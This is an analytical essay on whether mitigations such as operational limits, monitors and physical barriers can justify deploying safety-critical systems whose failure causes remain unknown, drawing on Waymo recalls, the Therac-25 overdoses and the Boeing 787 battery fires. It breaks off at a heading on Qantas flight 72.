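# Can mitigating a failure replace understanding its cause? Unexplained failures in safety-critical autonomous systems

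## The question, its terms and the argument to be tested

Driverless cars, automated flight controls and industrial robots are safety-critical systems, meaning that people can die when they fail. When such a system fails, its makers usually try to find the cause and remove it, but sometimes they cannot find it. The failure may be too rare to reproduce, or it may arise in a neural network, which contains no written rule that an engineer could correct. The makers can still contain the damage, monitor for the failure and have the system behave more cautiously when it appears, or keep the system away from the places where it happens. The question is whether such measures are enough to justify putting the system into service while the cause remains unknown.

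Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, faced a version of this question in 2026. On 11 April one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put what it called operational mitigations in place. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. The details come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form on which Waymo notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety. The form has a field headed "Description of the cause", and Waymo left it blank. Elsewhere on the form the company wrote that the driving system had wrongly put the avoidance of other freeway hazards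 first "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. Those are two quite different things to go wrong, and neither phrase explains why it went wrong. (Waymo's engineers may of course have known more than the company filed.)

After the May events, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed". From 16 June it installed new software that improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. The company also allowed more use of remote assistance. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

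Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quoted the DMV's spokesman, who noted that the new incursions came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the company had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Waymo then filed a second closed-lane recall but did not yet have a remedy. It knew of no collisions or injuries from the events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic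 Control* (2026).

Suppose that Waymo, or a company like it, gets further than this. Its cars nearly always detect when they have entered a closed lane, and they then slow down, stop or call for help, but nobody can find out why they enter closed lanes. Should the company run them on freeways again?

### From trigger to harm

Much of engineers' standard vocabulary for how systems break down goes back to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is a flaw in the system, and it can lie dormant for a long time. Once something activates it, the fault produces an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system. If the error spreads far enough to change what the system does, the result is a failure. *A Survey on Resilience in the IoT* (2021) explains that this chain can repeat from one component to another, because the failure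 of one component is a fault for another that relies on it.

In the closed-lane case, the chain might begin with an unusual spacing of cones beside a slow lorry. This is the trigger, the condition that sets off the failure. The fault would lie somewhere in the network that interprets the camera images, or in the data Waymo used to train it. The error would be an internal picture of the road in which the closed lane appears open. The failure would be that the car drives into the lane. Harm would follow if a worker were in the way and the car did not stop.

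For the purpose of judging safety, a failure is an event in which the system does not do what safety requires. This definition covers more than departures from the specification. *Dependability and its Threats* (Avizienis, Laprie and Randell) also counts cases in which the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The wider definition suits driverless cars, because nobody can specify in advance every way a road crew might lay out cones.

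The failure mode is the observable way the system fails, here by driving into a closed lane. One failure mode can have several causes, and Waymo names two possible ones, joined by "and/or". The root cause is the condition in the design, the data or the organisation whose removal would prevent the failure. Engineers partly choose how far back to look for it. They might stop at a gap in the training data or go on to the review process that let the gap through.

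Sources define these words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international software standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, which reverses the order given above. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) keeps the fault first and defines a fault as a state and a failure as an event, so a faulty car may keep driving acceptably for some time.

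One way to fix a failure is to remove the fault that caused it. If engineers learned that the training data held too few closures of a certain kind, they could add more, retrain the network and check that the fault had gone. Mitigation is the general term for measures that leave the fault in place.

An operational limit restricts where, when, how fast or in what numbers the system may operate. It acts before the fault becomes active. For example, a car that stays off freeways never meets the freeway cones that would trigger the fault. The limit narrows the car's operational design domain, the conditions for which its makers designed the automated driving.

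A monitor checks the system while it runs and signals when the system seems to be failing. It can respond to an error, before the car has left its lane, or to a failure, once it has left but before anyone is harmed. The signal protects people only if it triggers a fallback, a simpler or more cautious behaviour that takes over. A car's fallback usually ends in a minimal risk condition, which is the stable state, most often a stop, that the car should reach when it cannot continue.

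Barriers act last, after the failure has happened. For example, a truck with a crash cushion, parked between traffic and a road crew, protects the crew from a car that enters the closed lane, regardless of why it entered.

Several mitigations together can be weaker than they look. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, recall the North American blackout of 2003, when backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems. This is called common-cause failure, in which two or more safeguards fail for the same reason. Low sun that hides the cones from the driving software will also hide them from a monitor that uses the same cameras.

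### How much harm remains

The risk that remains once the mitigations are in place is the residual risk. For a single failure mode, with a monitor and a fallback, a short formula gives it as a rate of harmful events:

R = λq(1 − df) + bh

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| R | harmful events per million miles | to be calculated |
| λ | failures per million miles | 2 |
| q | chance that an unhandled failure does harm | 0.1 |
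| d | coverage: the share of failures that the monitor detects in time to act on | 0.9 |
| f | chance that the fallback succeeds once the monitor has signalled a failure | 0.95 |
| b | false alarms per million miles | 20 |
| h | chance that a needless fallback does harm | 0.001 |

The values are invented for illustration and are not Waymo's. Without a monitor, the car fails twice per million miles and one failure in ten does harm, so there are 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 harmful failures per million miles, or one every five million miles.

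With the monitor, the car avoids harm whenever the monitor detects the failure and the fallback then works, which has probability df = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The remaining 0.145 of failures contribute 0.2 × 0.145 = 0.029 harmful events per million miles. The monitor also raises false alarms, which make the car slow down or stop for no reason, and occasionally another vehicle runs into it. This adds 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 harmful events per million miles. The total is R = 0.049, roughly a quarter of the original rate, and false alarms account for about two fifths of it.

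So a more sensitive monitor is not always safer. Suppose raising coverage from 0.9 to 0.99 triples false alarms to 60 per million miles. The harm from unhandled failures drops to about 0.012, the harm from false alarms rises to 0.06, and R rises to about 0.072. At the original settings, each additional percentage point of coverage prevents 0.0019 harmful events per million miles, and about two more false alarms over the same distance would cancel that gain.

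The measures along the chain change different parts of the formula. Removing a cause lowers λ, to zero if that was the only cause of the failure mode. An operational limit also lowers λ, by keeping the car away from triggers. Barriers lower q. The monitor determines d and b, while f and h depend on the fallback. The formula has no symbol for the cause, so someone who knew all six input values could calculate R without knowing why the car enters closed lanes. Much of the appeal of mitigation comes from this.

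The formula simplifies by treating all harms as equal, so a barrier that turns deaths into bruises would show up only if the maker counted the two separately. It also applies the same q to every unhandled failure, although the failures that the monitor misses may well be more likely to do harm than the others. If the average stays at one in ten but half of the missed failures do harm, the misses alone cause 0.1 harmful events per million miles. R then comes to about 0.125, two and a half times the figure above, even though coverage is still 90 per cent. Estimating coverage for a failure that the maker does not understand is a separate difficulty.

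### Assuming that the component will err

Some engineers recommend planning from the start as if the causes of failures in learned components, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, will stay unknown. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems with machine learning, advises treating a learned model as an unreliable component that errs "for unknown reasons at unknown times". Some patterns of error are known, such as an image classifier mistaking a dog for a wolf because the dog is standing in snow, and knowing them helps with testing and improvement. But no list of these patterns is complete, so a designer who waits for a complete one will not finish the system.

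The chapter illustrates this with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a system failure and works backwards to the events that could combine to produce it. In the example, a driverless train traps a passenger in its door if the camera model overlooks the passenger and the door's pressure sensor also fails, or if a member of staff overrides both. An analyst would normally break each event down into its own causes, but the chapter recommends treating the learned model's failure as a "basic event" with nothing beneath it. The designer then works on the rest of the tree, adding safeguards such as a second pressure sensor so that more things have to go wrong before anyone is hurt.

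*An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a 2017 paper on the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, gives a reason why mitigating a failure can work without understanding its cause. According to the paper, machine learning introduces its own faults, in the training set or the network's structure, but these can only produce an incorrect output for some input. Ordinary software fails in the same way, so the existing methods for tracing the consequences of a failure still apply.

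*Planning for Mistakes* also advises expecting mistakes without relying on predictions of how often they will occur or how they will be distributed. A worn axle breaks more or less at random, which engineers can account for in their calculations, but a learned model errs on particular inputs each time they come up. An obstacle detector with an average accuracy of 99.99 per cent might still consistently miss wheelchair users. This makes λ, in particular, hard to trust.

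### The argument for substitution

The engineering stance is advice about design. To get from there to a decision about deployment takes a longer argument, with four premises:

1. Whether to deploy a system should turn on the harm to expect from it, and not on whether anyone can explain its failures.
2. A maker can cut that harm without knowing the cause of a failure.
3. A maker can demonstrate the cut without knowing the cause.
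4. The cut lasts as the system and its surroundings change.

If all four hold, a maker that has brought the residual risk low enough may put the system into service with the failure unexplained.

Premise 1 is that only expected harm counts. In its favour, a road worker is safer if fewer cars enter the closed lane and those that do are slower, and an engineer's explanation of why they enter does not by itself make the worker any safer. Against it, one might hold that a company owes the public an explanation before it exposes people to a danger, however small. Someone could also accept the premise and still insist on an explanation, arguing that without one nobody can know what the expected harm is. That is an objection to the later premises.

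In the formula, d and f can rise while the fault remains, but whether they can rise far enough for premise 2 to hold depends on the failure. Waymo's June software slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in a construction zone, yet failure to recognise the zone was one of the two explanations the company had offered for the incursions. A safeguard that relies on an ability that is itself in doubt may not activate when it is needed.

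Premise 3 is about evidence. In the worked example, the mitigated car does harm about once every 20 million miles, so a maker that just waited to see whether the mitigation worked would wait a long time. Regulators do ask for some kind of demonstration. KQED reported that California's restriction will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

Premise 4 concerns change over time. A maker measures coverage on one version of the software and one season's roadworks, and then both change. Waymo's July recall report covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth generation of its driving system. The November closed-lane recall covered 4,488, and Rivers noted that these included the sixth generation as well. The return of the closed-lane incidents has more than one possible explanation. If the June remedy worked for a while and then stopped, that counts against premise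 4. If it never worked well, the problem lies with premise 3, because Waymo had relied on the remedy when it resumed freeway service. The remedy may also have dealt with one fault, while a different one now sends the cars into the same lanes.

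## What it takes to understand the cause of a failure

To tell which of these explanations is right, Waymo would have to know why its cars enter closed lanes. Engineers can understand the cause of a failure to different degrees. They may know only the trigger, or they may also know the mechanism, which is the series of steps from the trigger to the failure. They understand the cause most fully when they can also explain why the design, or the way the company builds and tests its software, allowed that mechanism into service.

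In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter about how Waymo's cars behave near school buses, NHTSA asked the company to describe the causal factors, failure mechanisms and failure modes separately.

### The overdoses at Tyler

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. Different people worked out the trigger, the mechanism and the underlying reasons at different times. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

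The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and this beam had to be about a hundred times stronger than the one for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path: magnets to spread the electrons, or the target and a filter for X-rays. The great danger was that the strong beam might come on while the turntable was in the electron position, with nothing to weaken it.

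On 21 March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and turned on the beam. The machine stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading that was far too low, so she pressed the key to continue. Later simulations indicated that the patient had received roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. He died five months after the accident. Engineers from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), ran the machine for a day but could not reproduce the message, and the hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same kind of correction, the same message appeared, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

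The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and went through the procedure with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. According to Leveson and Turner, it took the two of them a great deal of effort to find that the message depended on typing speed. It appeared if someone corrected the prescription quickly, as a practised operator does. An AECL engineer rang the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error. Hager told him he had to type faster, and then AECL could produce it too.

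Hager now knew the trigger. AECL described the mechanism to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Two parts of the program ran at the same time. One read the prescription and set the beam strength, but missed any correction made after it had finished reading. The other positioned the turntable using the corrected entry. A quick change from "x" to "e" could therefore leave the beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron position, and the software seems to have had no check for this mismatch.

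Leveson and Turner also looked for reasons in how the machine was developed. A single programmer had written the software over several years with very little documentation, and AECL seems to have tested it mostly as part of the whole machine. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. AECL had also decided to leave out some of the hardware safeguards of its earlier model, the Therac-20, and rely on software instead. These facts explain how such an error could reach patients and why there might be others, though Hager could not have worked out from them which keys to press to reproduce the error.

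### Testing a claimed cause

A claimed cause is more credible if engineers can use it to predict when the failure will and will not occur, and more credible still if they can use it to produce the failure deliberately. The hardest test is to remove the supposed cause, change nothing else and see whether the failure stops.

Fast typing, as an explanation for Malfunction 54, helps both to predict the malfunction and to reproduce it. It explains why a practised operator saw Malfunction 54 twice in three weeks while visiting engineers, who presumably typed more slowly, ran the machine all day without seeing it. After practising, Hager could produce the message at will.

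AECL had named a different cause eight months before the first Tyler overdose, and that explanation held up much worse. On 26 July 1985, in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 stopped five times while treating one patient and each time displayed that it had given no dose. An AECL technician later estimated that she had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads; a typical single treatment is around 200. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position to the computer, so its engineers wired the suspected errors into the equipment to see what would happen. They found that a single wrong signal could leave the computer unable to determine the turntable's position, and they corrected this weakness. The experiment showed that a faulty switch could mislead the computer, but not that a switch had failed in Hamilton. AECL's tests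 of the switch itself were inconclusive.

In its final report to the FDA, AECL admitted that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident", but it told hospitals that its changes had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. *The Therac-25 Incidents* suggests that AECL may have reached that number by multiplying the small probability of a switch failure by the probabilities that other safeguards would fail, treating all these failures as independent and leaving out the software.

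AECL modified the Therac-25 at Yakima, Washington, in early September 1985, and in December that machine overdosed a patient. The months in between without an overdose had provided little evidence that the modification worked. All the Therac-25s together gave six known overdoses in just under 20 months, and at that rate about four in ten three-month periods would pass without one even if nobody fixed anything.

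The wrong explanation also did some harm. The staff at Yakima noticed a striped burn on the patient's hip and looked into her chemotherapy and the wiring of her heating pad as possible causes. They did not believe the machine had overdosed her, and their physicist later said this was because of AECL's letter about the five orders of magnitude. AECL had also told hospitals they could go back to normal procedures once it had made the changes. If it had told them that it did not know what had happened in Hamilton, they would have had more reason to suspect the machine.

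Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose as well, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those in a later accident at Yakima, but nobody has established that it did.

### What understanding makes possible

Once Hager could produce the failure at will, he could measure the dose it delivered. His first reading was about 804 rads, but he realised that the detector had reached the top of its range. After adjusting his equipment he put the dose above 4,000 rads, and AECL then measured 25,000 on its own machine. During the first Tyler accident, the Therac-25's built-in dose monitor had shown a severe underdose, apparently because it too had reached the top of its range, so it missed the kind of overdose it was most needed to detect.

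Knowing the trigger is therefore useful even to a maker who plans to rely on mitigation. A maker who can produce a failure on demand can repeat it a thousand times and measure the fraction of failures that the monitor signals in time, which is the coverage, *d*, in the formula for residual risk. Without the trigger, the maker must wait for real failures or test the monitor on artificial ones, which may not be similar enough.

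Knowing a cause also helps people find related failures. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, heard about the Tyler accidents and wondered whether the older Therac-20 had the same problem. At first he could not reproduce it. But he had noticed that his machine, which the university used for teaching, blew fuses whenever a new class of students started, sometimes three times a week, and then not again for months. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. After two months, Borger traced the blown fuses to the error that had killed the patients in Tyler. The FDA then notified other Therac-20 users.

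In the Therac-20 the programming error was only a nuisance, because independent hardware circuits kept the beam from coming on. This counts in favour of mitigation, since the circuits had protected patients from the error for years before anyone knew it existed.

The third use of causal knowledge is deciding what to restrict. After the Hamilton accident, AECL told hospitals to check by eye that the turntable was in the right position before treating anyone. That was sensible if a switch was misreporting the position, but it would probably have done little at Tyler, where the mismatch arose after the operator had left the room and begun typing. A hospital that knew that typing was involved could have aimed its precautions at quick typed corrections. Without that knowledge, it could only stop using the machine or guess which precautions would help.

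Knowing the trigger is often enough to test a monitor or choose a restriction. Hager did not need to see the program to know what operators should avoid. But knowing the mechanism helps a good deal in predicting which other machines have the same problem.

### A named cause in Waymo's school bus recall

In 2025 Waymo named a mechanism for a failure other than the closed-lane one. On 22 September one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records the incident, which led the agency to open an investigation in October. Waymo filed a recall in December. It left the cause field blank, as it later did in its freeway filing, but described what had gone wrong elsewhere in the document, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

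Waymo's cars are programmed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing. The feature for giving way to buses predated the release and had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed an update that stopped the software from prioritising getting out of a bus's way over waiting for it. By then Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions.

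This account covers the trigger and the mechanism. In the filing, Waymo did not explain why its testing before the August release had missed the problem, or mention correcting the mistaken prediction. The update, as Waymo described it, changed what the car did when its software calculated that it was in the way.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses five times in Austin in November, after Waymo had said that its updates resolved the issue. Those five incidents are weak evidence that the update failed, because Waymo was still installing it until the 17th and some of the cars may not have had it yet. Later incidents are stronger evidence. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified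 came after Waymo reported the fix complete. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received "no citations since March" (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). St-Pierre (2026) reported the same claim in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Incidents can go uncited, because somebody has to record the car and the local authority has to act on it. Schools also close for much of the summer, which leaves fewer opportunities for incidents. Still, the 12 citations of autumn 2025 came within about seven weeks. If enforcement has stayed the same, none since March is a marked improvement.

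It is also compatible with what NHTSA found. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo completed the fix. Nearly a year then passed before the new query, and schools were open for perhaps 36 weeks of it. If NHTSA's count runs to the end of that period and just over half of the incidents came after the fix, the rate per school week could have dropped to about a quarter of its earlier level. If Waymo also drove more after the fix, the drop per mile would be larger. Bot Mutiny noted that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot work out the rate.

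Even so, the fix did not end the failure. Waymo may have misdiagnosed the cause, or it may have been right about one cause while another produces the same outward behaviour.

The evidence so far favours a second cause. Waymo's engineers found the mechanism while investigating an increase in cars passing school buses, which suggests that some cars were already doing so for other reasons. At least one later incident also happened differently. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, describes a car in Austin that stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and drove on only after a remote helper wrongly answered a query from the car about the bus's signals. This incident does not establish the cause of the other later ones, some of which may have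 involved the original mechanism in situations that the update did not cover.

Waymo could settle much of this from its records. If the software determined in the later incidents that the vehicle was blocking the bus, the remedy was inadequate. If it did not recognise the bus at all, or misread the lights, the company has another cause to find. The removal test is less useful here because the November update also contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses. If the incidents had stopped, outsiders could not have told which change stopped them.

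How far to trust Waymo's next diagnosis depends on which explanation is right. If Waymo misunderstood the first set of incidents, its way of finding causes is in doubt. If there was a second cause, its methods may be sound, but finding one cause of a failure mode doesn't rule out others.

### Failures with no single faulty part

In the mechanism Waymo described, the failure came from a combination of two features, neither of which was obviously a flaw by itself. Giving way to buses is good driving, and the new prediction method was presumably better in most situations. In a neural network, a failure can depend on a very large number of such combinations.

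Suppose that a network adds up the evidence that a lane is open, and treats the lane as open if the total is above 1. In one image of a closed lane, ten details, such as a wide gap between cones or a car ahead in the lane, contribute 0.11 each. The total is 1.1, so the car drives into the lane. Removing any one detail lowers the total to 0.99, and the car stays out. If a detail counts as a cause whenever removing it keeps the car out, then all ten details caused the failure, although each is reasonable evidence of an open lane in most images.

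An eleventh detail of the same weight brings the total to 1.21. Taking one away leaves 1.1, so the car still drives in. No single detail passes the removal test any longer, although together they produced the failure. Real networks combine far more numbers in more complicated ways, so an engineer who looks inside for the faulty part may find that there is none.

An engineer may still be able to find the trigger. The image classifier in *Planning for Mistakes*, which mistook a dog for a wolf because of the snow, is an easy case. An engineer could show it the same dog on grass and other dogs in snow, and check whether the error depends on the background. This tests prediction and reproduction without examining the network's internals.

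Testing a suspected cause by removing it is harder. Suppose engineers blame a shortage of night-time closures in the training data, add some and retrain the network, and the vehicle stops entering closed lanes. Retraining can change every number in the network, so the failure might have gone away for an unrelated reason. A fairer test would also retrain a second copy of the original network with the same number of extra images of something else. If only the copy with the night-time closures improved, and did so consistently over several training runs, the engineers would have good evidence that the missing images were the cause, though they still could not say where in the network the error had been.

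NHTSA partly allowed for this problem in its December 2025 letter to Waymo. It asked for a brief explanation of the software's decisions in each school bus incident. Where video did not make the car's behaviour "fully interpretable", it also asked for views of the perception, planning or other elements that had influenced that behaviour. Such views can show that the car detected the bus but wrongly predicted what the bus would do next. That is often enough to choose a remedy, as it was for Waymo's November update, even when nobody can explain why the network made that prediction.

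### Where to stop looking

Some safety researchers object to the idea of finding *the* root cause because investigators partly choose how far back to look. A heading in slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, reads "Selection of a 'Root Cause' is Arbitrary". According to the slides, some important influences, such as pressure to get a product out, also do not appear in the chain of events behind an accident. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture notes on system safety, warns that believing in a root cause gives people an illusion of control, and that they fix symptoms but not the process that produced them, then have the same accident again.

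Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, has long been one of the critics. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), she argued that most safety engineering tools, including fault trees, are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete.

Hospitals have had similar trouble with root cause analysis, which they adopted from industries such as aviation. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient who received the wrong lens in a cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double-check had failed. The hospital responded with training, better documentation, a poster and a new protocol that stressed the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received the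 wrong lens, this time chosen by the surgeon.

Peerally and colleagues also described how investigators working to a deadline, inside the organisation that they are investigating, may stop at a "cause of mutual convenience". It tends to be one that the organisation can deal with cheaply. AECL's microswitch looks a little like this. It was a small part that the company could redesign within weeks, whereas suspicion of the software would have raised doubts about the whole machine. (There is no evidence that AECL chose it for that reason.)

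One popular way to look for the cause of a failure is to ask "why?" five times in a row. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, pointed out that the method's popularity in healthcare does not come from evidence that it works.

Defenders of root cause analysis accept much of this but still want to keep the method. British Safety Council's *Looking for the root cause* grants that an accident might easily have turned out otherwise, but says there is a "solid case" for asking why someone made a mistake and why other precautions did not prevent the harm. Without these questions, investigators often stop at the mistake. Peerally and colleagues themselves think the method has value. They want trained investigators to use it, and hospitals to compare many incidents and check whether the remedies worked.

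The defenders seem right that an arbitrary stopping point does not make the causes arbitrary. Fast typing set off the Tyler overdoses whether or not an investigator asks why one person wrote all the software. How far back to look depends on what one wants to prevent. Correcting the software error that fast typing triggered prevents one kind of overdose, while better software engineering might have prevented several.

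Another complaint is that the method works poorly for rare and complicated events. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of how community mental health services investigate incidents, reports this complaint about investigations of suicides, which rarely find a root cause. The complaint applies less to machines, because engineers can rerun a car's software on the recorded scene and change one thing at a time, which investigators can't do with the events before a suicide. It still applies somewhat when the failure depends on conditions that nobody recorded.

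None of the critics recommends that makers give up on understanding failures. Leveson and Turner wanted investigators to look at more causes, including organisational ones. But they also held that complex software will always have another bug, and the later history of the Therac-25 supports this, because fixing each software flaw as it was found did not make the machine safe. In January 1987, nine months after Hager had found the trigger at Tyler, the Therac-25 at Yakima overdosed a second patient.

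That February, AECL announced changes that included hardware to measure the radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse if the level was unsafe. Leveson and Turner describe it as protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. AECL could design it without knowing what might cause a dangerous pulse, as long as it knew how to recognize one.

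## Barriers that limit the damage whatever the cause

Some barriers limit damage without detecting anything, unlike AECL's new hardware on the Therac-25, which had to detect a dangerous pulse before it could shut off the beam. A strong enough steel box around a battery contains a fire whether a manufacturing flaw, a bad charger or something nobody has thought of started it. Such barriers provide the best evidence that mitigation can replace an explanation, and the best-known example is on the Boeing 787.

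### The Boeing 787 battery

The 787 carries two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. The main battery powers selected equipment, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston. A mechanic saw two flames on the case of the auxiliary power unit's battery and could not put them out. Firefighters needed more than an hour to remove the battery, and one received a minor burn. Nine days later, the main battery failed in flight on an All Nippon Airways 787, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded the country's 787s that day.

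Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent (burst its safety disc and release hot gas) about once in 10 million flight hours. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two such events in that time would have been less than 1 in 70,000. The estimate came from about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. Investigators found no documented comparison of those cells' working conditions with conditions on an aircraft.

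The NTSB traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one of two neighbouring cells. The short circuit set off thermal runaway, in which a cell's heat drives reactions that produce more heat, and the runaway spread to the other cells. Nobody could establish what caused the short circuit, partly because the heat had destroyed the evidence, but investigators found several possible causes. At the factory of the Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa, they noticed that the process could wrinkle the cells' wound electrodes and that welding could scatter metal particles near open cells. In a laboratory test, a riveted joint in one cell reached 157°C.

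France's accident investigator, the BEA, doubted some of these candidates. It pointed out that nobody had found metal debris in the burnt battery or proved that wrinkles caused harmful deposits of lithium. It also called the short circuit a "way point" in the chain of events and asked the NTSB to state in its findings that the root cause was unknown. The NTSB printed the comment in an appendix but did not change its findings.

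Boeing redesigned the battery without waiting for the cause to be found. The redesign, which the FAA made mandatory in April 2013, began with the cells and the charger. Boeing wrapped each cell in electrical insulation, added locking nuts to keep terminals from working loose and overheating, and improved condensation drainage. It also changed the charger to keep the cells within a narrower voltage range, and the factory had to meet stricter manufacturing and testing requirements.

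Boeing made a second group of changes to stop a failing cell from setting off its neighbours. It put more insulation between the cells, protected the wiring with heat-resistant sleeves and added vents to the battery case so that hot gas could escape. It also placed the case inside a sealed stainless steel enclosure, connected to the outside of the aircraft by a titanium duct. If pressure builds in the enclosure, a thin metal disc bursts and the gas and smoke leave the aircraft through the duct.

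The changes to the cells and charger were meant to remove possible causes. Peggy Gilligan, the FAA's head of aviation safety, explained the reasoning at a June 2013 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Lessons Learned From the Boeing 787 Incidents* (2013). She said that because nobody knew the root cause, Boeing had identified what might have led to either event and designed against all of it. The subcommittee's chairman put the number of possible causes at four or five. This approach works only if the true cause is among them. The steel enclosure and the insulation between the cells do not depend on Boeing having identified the true cause. In the formula for residual risk, they lower *q*, the chance that a failure does harm, but do not change λ, the rate of failures.

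The 787 returned to service that spring. On 14 January 2014, mechanics at Tokyo's Narita airport saw white smoke coming from a Japan Airlines 787 before a flight. One cell in the main battery had overheated and vented. The failure had not spread to the other seven, and nobody was hurt.

The changes to the cells had not ended the failures, but this time the damage stayed in one cell. The event was a real test of the insulation but a much easier one for the steel enclosure, which Boeing had designed for a runaway of the whole battery. The evidence that the enclosure could withstand such a runaway still came from Boeing's tests and analysis.

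Boeing's safety assessment classed a battery fire as catastrophic, and certification guidance expects a catastrophic event less than once in a billion flight hours. Cells had vented about once every 26,000 flight hours. If the new cells vented as often, the barriers could let only about one venting in 38,000 become a catastrophe. The FAA's list for the redesign had about 20 tests. Even if every one had been a full battery fire, 20 successes would have been far too few to demonstrate that reliability statistically. The case for the enclosure therefore has to rest on the physics of how much heat and gas eight cells can give off and how much more than that the enclosure can withstand.

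### Objections to the redesign

Rick Larsen, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked at the hearing whether the FAA's original conditions for the battery had been strict enough. He cited a warning from congressional auditors that FAA staff "may struggle to understand" the equipment they certify. The BEA recommended that Boeing and its suppliers keep studying how the short circuits arise. FlightGlobal (2014) noted that Boeing had kept the same cell chemistry and that the changes would not prevent a cell from venting.

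A joint FAA and Boeing team concluded in March 2014 that the 787 "met its intended safety level". That November, however, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit in the original battery, and the FAA for not noticing this omission. The NTSB described Boeing's tests of the new battery as consistent with its own recommendations, and pointed out that the steel enclosure went beyond what the FAA's conditions required.

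Most of these objections concern how often cells will fail or who checks the design. They would matter more if the enclosure worked only against rare failures or failures of a particular kind. A more awkward problem is that a battery that fails stops supplying power, even if the enclosure contains the failure safely. The main battery has to supply some equipment when other power sources fail, and the enclosure cannot help if the battery fails at the same time. The two batteries are also the same model, so a shared flaw could disable both. If engineers knew the cause of the short circuits, they could judge how likely that is.

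### Qantas flight 72

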